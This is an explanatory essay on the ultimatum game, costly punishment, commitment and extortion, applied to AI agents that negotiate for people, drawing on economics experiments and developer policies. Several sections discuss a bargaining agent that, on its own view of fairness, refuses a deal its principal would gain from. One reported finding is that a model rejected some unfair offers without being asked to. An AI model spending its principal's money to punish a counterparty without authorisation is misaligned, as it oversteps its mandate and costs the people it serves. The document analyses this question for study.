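# When an AI agent should pay a cost to punish an unfair offer

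## The ultimatum game and the problem of costly refusal

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game from economics. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. They play once and do not haggle. John Harsanyi described games of this type in 1961, and Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on one in 1982. Economists and psychologists have used it ever since as the simplest version of a common bargaining problem, whether to turn down a deal that is lopsided but still better than nothing.

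AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people now face the same problem. An agent that rejects a poor offer gives up some gain to deny the other side a gain too. This may be ordinary resistance to exploitation, but it may also be extortion. "I refuse anything under half" and "I refuse anything under nine tenths" are rules of the same form, so an agent that can follow one can also follow the other.

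### The rules

In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a fixed sum of money with a responder. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, call the proposer's share x and the responder's share y, where neither is negative and x + y equals the whole sum. The responder sees the offer and sets δ to 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. The proposer then earns δx and the responder earns δy. If the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $3, the proposer gets $7 and the responder $3 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Because the sum is fixed, the players can waste money only through rejection.

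Real bargains resemble the ultimatum game when neither side has anyone else to deal with. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value, and any price in between leaves both better off. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of that $3,000, the same share as $1 out of $10. Unlike the laboratory game, a real car sale also allows counteroffers and may affect reputations.

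### Backward induction

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. In the ultimatum game, the responder decides last. The responder gets y dollars by accepting an offer of y and nothing by rejecting it. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts any offer above zero, even one cent.

Now go back a step, to the proposer. A proposer who knows that the responder reasons this way knows that every offer of a cent or more will succeed. Each further cent in the offer is a cent out of the proposer's pocket. So the proposer offers one cent and keeps $9.99. (At an offer of exactly zero the responder gets nothing either way and might do either, so there is strictly speaking another solution, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. The two differ by a cent.)

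The argument assumes that the responder wants only money and the proposer knows this, that the game does not affect later dealings, and that the responder cannot commit to a decision before seeing the offer. People often reject low offers, so at least one of these assumptions fails for them.

The answer changes if we drop the backward reasoning and require only a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder plans to reject everything below $5 and the proposer offers exactly $5. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing and a higher one would earn less than $5, so the proposer has no reason to change strategy. The responder has no reason to change either, because she gets $5 and never has to carry out the plan to reject. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works with $9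 or two cents in place of $5, and Güth and Kocher note that every possible division of the sum is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

Backward induction adds a test of the plan at points the game never reaches. If an offer of $4 did arrive, a responder who wants money would not give up $4 by rejecting it. The plan therefore fails the test, as does every other plan to reject an offer worth having. Game theorists call a pair of strategies that passes at every point a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept due to Reinhard Selten. This requirement eliminates both the even split and the nine-to-one split in the responder's favour, because each relies on a plan to reject lower offers that are still worth having.

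### Thresholds, punishment and commitment

A responder's threshold is the smallest offer they will accept. For the responder in the previous argument, who cares only about money, it is one cent. The disagreement point is what each side gets if there is no deal. In the ultimatum game, both sides get nothing. In the car example, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps their money.

Rejecting a positive offer is costly punishment, an act that lowers both someone else's payoff and one's own. Güth and Kocher describe it as burning money. When $10 is being split, turning down $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, while turning down $4 costs them $4 and $6. A responder who insists on at least $9 and is offered $8 has to give up $8 to deprive the proposer of $2. Relative to the harm it does, punishment is cheap when the offer is stingy and expensive when the offer is generous but the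 responder wants more.

A responder who cares only about money will not refuse a low offer once it is made, even if refusing would cost little. It could still gain a good deal from having been unable to accept such an offer, provided the proposer knew. This is commitment, which means fixing one's future conduct in advance in a way the other side can come to know. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" is no use if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore walk away from a higher price, and because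 he can prove this, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

The bet works only if the seller can see it, cannot get the third party to release the buyer, and has not made the same kind of commitment first. If both sides commit, they can lose the whole bargain. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, each able to sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives. If the letters cross, both parties are bound to incompatible terms, and a sale that would have suited them both does not happen.

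Schelling also distinguishes two things people do when they threaten. Someone who warns that he will fight if attacked may only be describing what he would want to do anyway. Someone else may threaten an act he would have no incentive to carry out, hoping that the prospect of mutual harm will be enough. This second kind of threat needs a commitment behind it, and if it succeeds, nobody has to carry it out. On this account, a responder who cares only about money and announces a $5 threshold is making a threat. Other writers define threats more narrowly, and they disagree about which definition is right.

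### Three cases

A responder makes it known that he will reject any offer below $5 out of the $10, and the proposer believes him. The proposer's best reply is to offer $5.

Another responder will reject any offer below $9. The proposer believes this and offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. Yudkowsky describes a proposer that simulates the responder, tries every offer from $1 to $9, finds that only $9 is accepted, and gives in. The proposer gives up nine tenths of the money by the same reasoning that leads a responder to accept one cent.

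Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* opens with a case in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If she makes no threat, or if he refuses and she doesn't press it, both still have $10,000.

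| Case | Declared act | Result if the other side gives in | Result if the act happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 refusal | Reject any offer under $5 | Responder $5, proposer $5 | Responder $0, proposer $0 |
| $9 refusal | Reject any offer under $9 | Responder $9, proposer $1 | Responder $0, proposer $0 |
| Button | Destroy Bob's money unless he pays $1,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

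In each row, one side says it will do something that would leave both sides worse off than if the other gave in. Backward induction gives the same result in all three cases. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so if she cares only about money she will not press it, and Bob can ignore her. The responder who would reject $4 is in the same position. Anything that makes the $5 refusal credible, whether a bet, a reputation or a line of code, would also make the $9 refusal and Alice's threat credible.

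The button is also not an obviously weak threat. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, assesses such threats with three ratios. The first compares what Alice stands to gain, $1,000, with what she risks, $500, and equals 2. The second compares the $1,000 Bob loses by paying with the further $9,000 he loses if he refuses and she presses the button, and equals 1/9. The third compares the damage to Bob with the cost to Alice, and equals 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only when the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1, and the button meets all three conditions. He offers these as rules of thumb, not as results derived from a theory of how the two would play. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and her demand would be much less plausible.

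*Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the stronger claim that the payoffs of extortion have the same structure as those of bargaining over gains from trade. Pressing the button would cost Bob $10,000 and Alice $500, so the two have $10,500 to divide if she doesn't press it. If Bob pays, Alice ends up $1,500 better off than if she had pressed it, and Bob $9,000 better off. She is therefore asking for about 14% of the total. The $5 refusal is a demand for 50% and the $9 refusal a demand for 90%, so Alice would be the most modest of the three if only the share demanded mattered.

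Hardly anyone would judge her that way. Most people would call the $5 refusal standing up for oneself, and they would call the button extortion, which is a crime. People would probably disagree more about the $9 refusal. It looks like greed when the $10 is a gift from an experimenter, but the car seller in Yudkowsky's example who holds out for $7,700 is also demanding nine tenths of the gain, and some people would say he was only driving a hard bargain.

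Bob objects that his gains should not be measured from the outcome in which Alice presses the button, because without her threat he would have kept his $10,000. His objection relies on a baseline, or default, for judging whether an act harms someone or merely fails to help them. Baumann thinks the best attempts to define extortion rely on some default of this kind, but he calls the notion vague. *Extortion and trade negotiations* illustrates the difficulty with two people who must trade food for water or die. It is unclear whether the default is that both die or that they trade at least enough to live.

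Baumann's explanation of why people judge the cases differently is mainly practical. If Bob pays, others learn that threatening him is profitable, whereas a person who strikes a good bargain attracts more offers of trade. Most people are worse off in a world with extortion, so they have reason to condemn the practice as a whole. The possibility of retaliation against uncooperative behaviour, by contrast, can keep people cooperating. On that view, whether refusing $1 deserves approval depends on the effects of such refusals over many encounters, and a rule that demands $9 might not have good effects.

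### An agent that bargains for someone else

The question is now practical. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are already negotiating supplier contracts, and that companies still have to work out how much authority to give them. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side's interests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. One employee wanted his agent to be nice and not haggle, while another told his to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Anthropic does not recommend running agents this way outside an experiment,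 and it notes that legal and policy frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

The responder in the textbook game gives up their own money by refusing an offer, but an AI agent gives up the money of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If the agent turns down $2 out of indignation, the principal loses the $2 and might have preferred to accept it.

The agent's rule can also be set before any offer arrives, and the same rule can govern many negotiations. Schelling saw the use of this, and describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and no more, and whose directors cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows all that, the buyer wins. A principal could give an AI agent similar instructions, and counterparties might learn them by testing the agent or reading its code. It is unclear whom such openness would favour. *Factors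 of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might hold back because it foresees a refusal, but the target might just as well pay because it foresees that the threatener is committed.

So the agent, or whoever designs it, has to choose a policy, not just an answer to one offer. When should the agent give up some of its principal's gain to deprive the other side of theirs? What policy would allow it to refuse $1 without also allowing it to demand $9 or press Alice's button?

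One view is that an AI agent should accept any offer better than no deal, since its job is to get its principal the most it can from the offer in front of it. Another is that it should reject unfair offers roughly as people do, because an agent known to accept anything will get the worst terms in every bargain. Yudkowsky proposes that it reject an unfair offer with a probability just high enough that the other side does not profit by making it. Other writers look for bargaining rules under which no one gains from having the power to destroy. Another approach is to leave fairness unresolved and try to make failed bargains less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent a substitute goal, so that threats target that goal instead of what its principal really values.

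## The case for accepting any offer better than no deal

The simplest policy for a bargaining agent is to accept any offer that leaves its principal better off than no deal. Such an agent never gives up money to punish anyone. It also can't refuse offers to extort a larger share, because an agent that will take $1 out of $10 cannot also hold out for $9. Defenders of the policy can argue that refusing an offer once it has been made only loses money, and that the money belongs to the principal.

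"No deal" has to include whatever the principal would do next, such as buying elsewhere, waiting or asking for a better price. An agent that turns down $960 because it expects the seller to come down to $900 is haggling, which the policy allows. The policy forbids only refusals that the agent expects to leave its principal worse off.

### Deciding once the offer is on the table

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation. A responder who cares only about money and has been offered $1 out of $10 can't raise the offer by rejecting it, so she accepts, as she did under backward induction.

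Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected gain, given that it performs that act. This choice can differ from the one under causal decision theory when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. On the usual analysis, though, the evidential agent also accepts an offer of $1. Proposers tend to offer more to a responder they know rejects $1, but this responder has already seen her offer, so rejecting it could not be evidence that she received $5.

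Both verdicts are for an isolated offer. If later proposers will hear about a refusal and raise their offers, refusing causes a gain as well as a loss, and causal decision theory can favour it. The evidential verdict can also change if a thousand copies of an agent run on the same rule. One copy's refusal is then evidence that the others refuse, and if other proposers can predict this before making their offers, it is also evidence that those offers will be higher.

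Nor do the verdicts tell a designer which rule to write in advance. A designer who believes in causal decision theory will choose the rule by its effects, and if proposers can read the rule, better offers are among those effects. She may therefore build an agent that refuses $1, although she would take the dollar herself if she faced the offer. (Some decision theories choose policies instead of acts, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse even after seeing the offer.)

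### What proposers can learn

Although a responder known to accept everything will get the minimum, a defender of accepting any offer better than no deal can reply that many dealings are one-shot and anonymous. In these, the proposer doesn't know whom he is facing and will never meet her again, so he can't adjust his offer to her habits, and she gains nothing by refusing.

That is right about a single responder, but an anonymous proposer still has to guess how responders in general behave. Suppose a fraction *a* of them accept anything and the rest refuse anything under $5. If the proposer offers $5, he keeps $5 for certain. If he offers $1, he keeps $9 only when the responder accepts, for an average of $9*a*. The low offer pays better once *a* is above 5/9, or about 56%. One person's agent barely changes that fraction, but a developer whose model does most of the bargaining in a market largely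 sets it. If that model accepts everything, proposers will offer $1 to everybody, including the responders who refuse it.

A bargaining policy is also easier to learn when software carries it out. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had students in an Osaka laboratory bargain over 100 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the model made the opening offer, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. The researchers also tested how it responded to every possible offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. A seller with access to the same model could run similar tests before a negotiation. He might not know which model the buyer uses or what private instructions it has, so his results would be an imperfect guide.

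In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same reasoning seems to apply to bargaining. The one-shot case probably fits an agent that sells one sofa to a stranger, but it fits badly when a company uses the same agent to bargain with the same few hundred suppliers, or when anyone can buy access to the model behind the agent.

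### A $40 saving

The argument from agency holds whether or not proposers can learn the agent's policy. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent needs a printer that the usual supplier sells for $1,000. Another seller, whose cost is $800, offers the same printer for $960 and will not go lower. The firm would gain $40 from the deal and the seller would gain $160. The agent has a rule against taking less than half of the total gain, so it buys from the usual supplier, and the firm loses $40 so that the seller will lose $160.

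If a human buyer rejected an unfair offer on principle, his employer could fairly ask who had authorized him to do so. Nobody at the firm has agreed to spend $40 to punish the seller. Anyone who enforces fairness at someone else's expense needs permission, and an instruction to buy a printer does not obviously give it.

The agent may also be wrong about whether an offer is unfair. Experimenters usually tell both players how much money there is to divide, but sellers seldom reveal their costs. If this seller's cost is really $930, he gains only $30 at a price of $960 while the firm gains $40, so the agent would be punishing someone who was taking the smaller share.

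Even when the agent is right that punishing a seller will improve his prices, only his other customers benefit if the firm never deals with him again. Some firms might be glad to pay for that, much as they give to charity, but the agent should leave that decision to the firm.

This argument has a limit, because a principal can authorise its agent to refuse an offer. A firm that tells its agent to pay no more than $900 has authorised it to refuse a price of $960. Principals also want different things, as the employees in Project Deal did, so an agent that assumes they all have the same preferences will get some of them wrong.

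Accepting every offer that beats no deal can also lose the firm money. If sellers learn that its agent will take any saving at all, they will charge $999, and the firm will save $1 on each printer instead of $40. Over 500 purchases, it will save $500 instead of $20,000, a loss it didn't authorise either. If refusing one offer of $960 had a good chance of preventing that loss, a sensible purchasing manager would want the agent to refuse, purely to save money.

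The case is harder when the gain from refusing is spread over many principals. Suppose 500 firms each buy one printer from the seller, all through copies of the same agent. If he knows that the agent refuses any price above $900, and $900 still leaves him $100 on each sale, every firm saves $100. But if he quotes one of them $960 anyway, that firm would prefer its own copy to accept, since it would still gain $40, and let the other copies do the refusing. The policy benefits the firms as a group, but each has a reason to want an exemption. No one firm can authorise the policy for the rest. The developer can impose it on all of them, but its customers would then bear the cost of any refusals.

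### How people judge a refusal by a machine

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, predicted that people would object to a machine punishing unfairness, whoever authorised it, but did not find this. They asked a representative US sample of 1,505 people how socially appropriate it would be to reject each of eleven offers in an ultimatum game, from nothing to the whole sum. One group rated a game between two humans, another rated a game in which a human had handed the responder's decision to a language model, and a third rated a game in which a model made the offer for a human. Participants earned a bonus for choosing the most common answer in their group, so their ratings show what they thought others would find appropriate, which may not be their own opinion.

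The scale ran from −1, very inappropriate, to +1, very appropriate. Across all eleven offers, participants did not rate rejections by a model significantly differently from rejections by a human. They rated the model's rejections 0.06 to 0.11 lower for the four lowest offers, but none of these gaps was significant after correction for testing eleven offers. The study may have been too small to confirm a slight objection to machine punishers, but a strong objection looks unlikely, at least in the United States in October 2025.

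This does not answer the mandate argument. The human in the scenario had already delegated the decision, so the model had some authority to reject the offer. The raters also lost nothing when it did, unlike a firm whose agent gave up $40.

A separate experiment suggests that people do hold models to particular standards when they handle someone else's money. In it, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated divisions of £10 in a dictator game, where one player alone decides the split. They rated an equal split the most appropriate whether a human or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that favoured the divider. The gap was widest, at 0.21, when the model gave away £4 and kept £6 for its principal.

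The American raters thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made it. For low offers, who made the offer had no significant effect. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous at its principal's expense. That would support the mandate argument, but the inference is indirect because the participants rated the rejection, not the offer.

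A refusal also takes money from whoever is behind the other agent, and the Osaka experiment bears on whether people care about that. The 78 participants played a game with up to three rounds of offers. A second player who rejected the opening offer could make a counteroffer, but the delay reduced her payoff to 40% of the share she then obtained. If she turned down 40 points, she could get at most 40 in the next round, and only by claiming all 100, so in practice rejecting 40 meant giving up points to punish the first player.

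Fu and colleagues counted any offer below 50 as unfair. Participants accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers from other humans and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4 when its points went to nobody. In a third group, participants had an even chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned by bargaining with someone else, so refusing an AI's offer could cost another participant money. That group accepted 97.6% of the AI's unfair opening offers.

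The researchers conclude that people become more willing to accept an unfair AI offer when a human may benefit. The result supports accepting lopsided offers in commerce, where the other agent nearly always works for someone. But the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, without saying outright that the AI's points could go to another person, so some may have accepted in the hope of helping themselves. Each group also had only 26 members, and the main test treated each member's several decisions as independent. The possible beneficiary also had no part in making the offer, whereas the printer seller chose his price, so people may feel less reluctant to take $160 from him.

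Participants in the second group turned down about one in seven unfair offers from a machine whose points were worthless to everyone. Judging by the counteroffers they then made, each refusal cost them money. Concern about another person's undeserved gain can't explain that. As a responder, GPT-5.4 similarly rejected about 18% of human offers below half. The researchers describe a prompt that covered only the rules, its role and the state of play, so it seems that a model may punish without being asked to.

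### What developers have published

Developers can settle some of this through the rules they write for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. When the other party is an AI agent, Claude should be courteous if the agent is, need not follow its instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be adversarial. Under these rules, Claude owes the printer seller honesty and consideration but no particular share of the $200, and the rules don't tell Claude whether to walk away when he takes most of it.

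Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, though it may keep its opinions to itself. This limits how Claude can bargain if it accepts any offer better than no deal. A human buyer who would take any saving can still bluff by telling the seller that $960 is out of the question. Claude could decline to reveal its limit, but it could not honestly say it would refuse $960 unless it was ready to do so.

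OpenAI replaced its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care among the five values in the new version and says it includes attention to those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. Those affected presumably include a seller, but this general wording doesn't specify how much his interests should weigh against the buyer's.

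An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, was more specific about authority. It barred models from adopting goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Its examples were whistleblowing and vigilantism, not bargaining. A model could take such considerations into account only as a means of carrying out its instructions. In the printer case, that rule would seem to allow a refusal meant to get the firm a lower price, but not one meant to give the seller what he deserves. OpenAI may since have changed the rule. Its *Model Release Notes* list two further updates before the October 2026 rewrite, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the rewritten Spec similar in philosophy and in practice to the old one.

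In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also required an agent and its user to agree on the scope of the agent's authority, including how much money it may spend and when it must stop for approval. In its release notes, OpenAI compares this to a consultant's scope of work. In one of its examples, an agent proposes a $4,000 budget for a business trip and asks the user to confirm it before booking anything. Before contacting any seller, a purchasing agent could similarly ask the firm whether it is willing to give up a $40 saving when the seller would keep $160.

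## The case for rejecting unfair offers as people do

People regularly reject offers that would leave them better off than no deal, and an agent that bargains for them could do the same. Defenders of this view think human refusals express a sound concern for fairness. Refusing costs money, but it is also part of the reason few proposers offer as little as a cent. Experiments have shown a good deal about when and why people refuse, but whether an agent should copy them is a separate question. A common habit may be unwise, and the agent would be spending someone else's money.

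### How often people refuse

In many early bargaining experiments the participants talked face to face, so looks or prior acquaintance could affect the result. Werner Güth wanted a simpler test. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had participants divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), count 79 offers in that experiment. Of these, 61% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and 8% were below 20%. In a pool of 875 offers from this and later studies in several countries, 71% were between 40% and 50%, and about 4% were below 20%.

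Yudkowsky quotes one set of acceptance rates for a $10 game. The last column below multiplies each rate by what the proposer keeps.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

On these figures, a proposer does about equally well offering $4 or $5, and badly offering anything less. Güth and Kocher draw the same conclusion from the wider literature. The surveys agree less about very low offers, perhaps because so few people make them. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20% of the sum, while Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, put the chance that such offers are rejected at 40% to 60%. If only 40% of responders refuse $1, a proposer who offers it earns $5.40 on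 average, which is more than he gets from an even split.

Proposers also give less when the other player cannot refuse. In this version, called the dictator game, they give away between 10% and 25% on average, according to the same survey, so fear of rejection explains some but not all of their generosity in the ultimatum game.

### A dislike of being behind

In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt explain refusals by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones who have less. For two players, each person's satisfaction is

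own payoff − *a* × (how far behind she is) − *b* × (how far ahead she is).

Here *a* measures her dislike of being behind and *b* measures her dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than *a*. If both are zero, she cares only about money.

Now let the sum be 1 and suppose the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, she has *s*, he has 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both then have nothing and neither is behind. She accepts if

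*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

The right-hand side is her threshold as a share of the sum. With *a* = 0.5 it is 0.5/2, or a quarter, so she refuses anything under $2.50 out of $10. With *a* = 1 it is a third, or $3.33. Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an *a* as high as 4, which gives $4.44. The threshold approaches one half as *a* grows but never reaches it. If proposers can offer only whole dollars, a responder with *a* above 2 refuses anything under $5.

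She never refuses $9. If she were offered $8, she would be $6 ahead, and accepting would be worth 8 − 6*b*. That is more than $2 because *b* is below 1, whereas rejecting is worth nothing.

We can also read *a* as a price. When she is behind, she will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other side at least (1 + *a*)/*a* dollars, which is $3 when *a* is 0.5, $2 when it is 1 and $1.25 when it is 4. She won't give up a dollar to destroy a dollar or less. A responder holding out for $9 has to do that when he is offered $8.

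This responder also needs no bet or binding contract to make her refusal credible. If her *a* is 1, she would rather have nothing than accept $2, so her plan to refuse that offer survives backward induction. A proposer who knows her preferences has to take her plan seriously. This credibility is perhaps the best reason for wanting an agent to share the human disposition.

A proposer who knows that her *a* is 1 will still offer only about $3.33, not an even split, unless he dislikes being ahead so much that he would rather share. If he doesn't know her *a*, his best offer depends on the mix of people he might meet. Fehr and Schmidt work with a population in which 30% have an *a* of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A proposer who wants only money then does best by offering about $3.33, which nine in ten responders accept, so he averages $6.00. Everyone would accept $4.44, but he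 would earn only $5.56. If he offered $2.50, four in ten would refuse and he would average only $4.50.

### Where the limit of one half comes from

The limit depends on treating an equal split as the fair one. Under that assumption, an agent can refuse $1 but can't hold out for $9, which looks like what a designer wants. Fehr and Schmidt defend the assumption for the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles by chance.

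People's idea of a fair split changes with the experimental setup. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants bid for the two roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, and hardly anyone split the money equally; responders got about a third. When experimenters gave the proposer's role to the people who had done better in a quiz, those people also felt entitled to more and tended to judge their entitlement in their own favour.

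Suppose a responder thinks her fair share is *f*, and minds falling short of it as much as Fehr and Schmidt's responder minds falling short of half. She values an offer *s* below *f* at *s* − 2*a*(*f* − *s*), which is Fehr and Schmidt's formula when *f* is one half. The lowest offer she will accept is 2*af*/(1 + 2*a*), which approaches *f* as *a* grows. If she thinks she deserves nine tenths of $10 and her *a* is 4, she will accept no less than $8. She rejects $7 as sincerely as the other responder rejects $2, and a proposer who reasons by backward induction has no more reason to doubt that she will.

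So a dislike of unfairness doesn't by itself distinguish the $5 refusal from the $9 one. A designer who copies that dislike into an agent also has to decide what counts as a fair share in cases like the car sale and the printer sale, where nobody assigned the roles by lot.

### What else the proposer could have offered

Another weakness of the 1999 model is that its responder considers only who ends up with what, while real responders also care how the offer came about. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) showed this by varying the proposer's options. In every game, he could offer an 8/2 split, keeping $8 and giving $2. Depending on the game, his alternative was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, or he had none. Accepting 8/2 gave the responder $2 in every game.

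The refusal rate for the 8/2 offer ranged from 9% to 44%. If people cared only about the final amounts, they would have refused it equally often each time.

| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8/2 | Kindness of 8/2 in Rabin's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −1/2 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −1/2 |
| None | 18% | 0 |
| 10/0 | 9% | +1/2 |

The last column comes from a model that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 1993, in which people want to be kind to those who mean them well and to hurt those who mean them harm. Fehr and Schmidt's survey gives the formula. Take the most and the least that the proposer could have given the responder. The fair payoff is halfway between them, and his kindness is what he gave minus the fair payoff, divided by the distance between the most and the least. A man who gives $2 when he could have given $5 has a kindness of (2 − 3.5)/3, or −1/2. If he could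 otherwise have given only $0, the fair payoff is $1 and his kindness is +1/2. (These figures suppose that he expects the responder to accept.)

Rabin's model predicts the right direction, but it can't explain why anyone refuses an offer when the proposer had no choice or picked the kinder option. It also treats 5/5 and 2/8 as equally good alternatives, whereas responders seem to put little blame on a proposer who won't give away $8 and keep only $2. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) explain this by arguing that 2/8 is hardly a reasonable offer to expect.

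Rabin's formula also can't be programmed as it stands, partly because its result depends on the unit of money. The responder's satisfaction is her money + the proposer's kindness × (1 + her kindness to him). Her kindness is 0 if she accepts 8/2 and −1 if she rejects it. If he could have offered 5/5, his kindness is −1/2, so accepting is worth 2 − 1/2, or 1.5, and rejecting is worth 0. She therefore accepts. If the same money is counted in units of ten dollars, accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3, so she rejects. Fehr and Schmidt criticise the model for this dependence and for having too many equilibria, some of them quite implausible.

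Falk and Fischbacher combine the two ideas. In their model, a responder minds getting less than the proposer, but she minds it fully only if he could have treated her better. If he couldn't, she multiplies the unfairness by a personal factor between 0 and 1. Her chance of accepting a share *s* below one half is *s*/(*r*(1 − 2*s*)(1 − *s*)), capped at 1, where *r* is how strongly she wants to reciprocate. If *r* is 2, she accepts $1 out of $10 about 7% of the time, $2 about 21%, $3 about 54% and $4 always. If a random device made the offer and her personal factor is 0.2, she accepts $1 about 35% of the time and $2 always. She too accepts every offer of half or more.

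People also care about what the proposer knew. In an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders rejected unequal splits of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in chip value.

This makes the human disposition look more sensible than a simple dislike of getting less than the other person. Refusing someone who could have offered half gives him, and people like him, a reason to offer more next time, while refusing someone who had nothing better to offer changes nothing. But leniency towards people without a choice is easy to exploit. At the rejection rates Falk and colleagues found, a proposer who can offer only 8/2 averages $6.56, against $4.48 for one who makes the same offer when he could have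 made an equal one. A company could therefore gain by giving its sales agent no authority to lower the price, much as Schelling's buyer does with the absent board. In the experiment the researchers imposed the restriction, and responders might be less forgiving of a proposer who had chosen the restriction himself. A purchasing agent would often find it hard to tell whether a seller's restriction was imposed or chosen.

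### Higher stakes and other buyers

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the threshold is the same share of the sum whether the players are dividing $10 or $10,000. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes the experiment that did most to test this. Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India, where they could afford stakes that were very large by local standards. Their 916 participants divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage low offers, because otherwise they would have had few refusals to study.

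As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to refuse a low one, with refusals almost disappearing at the highest stakes. Someone who refuses a fifth of 20 rupees loses about twenty minutes' pay, while refusing a fifth of 20,000 rupees means losing 320 hours' pay, or eight weeks of full-time work. Polachek and colleagues pass on a warning that the sample was fairly small for measuring the effect of stakes. Earlier experiments, including one in Indonesia where the sum equalled three months' income, had found that offers fell little at high stakes.

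Competition can make responders less willing to refuse unfair offers, even when little money is at stake. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper describes an experiment in France in which one proposer faced several responders, and a random draw chose among those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of responders would take an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the money. Those responders may have disliked unfairness as much as anyone, but a responder can't prevent an unequal outcome if somebody else will accept, so refusing only removes her own chance of being chosen.

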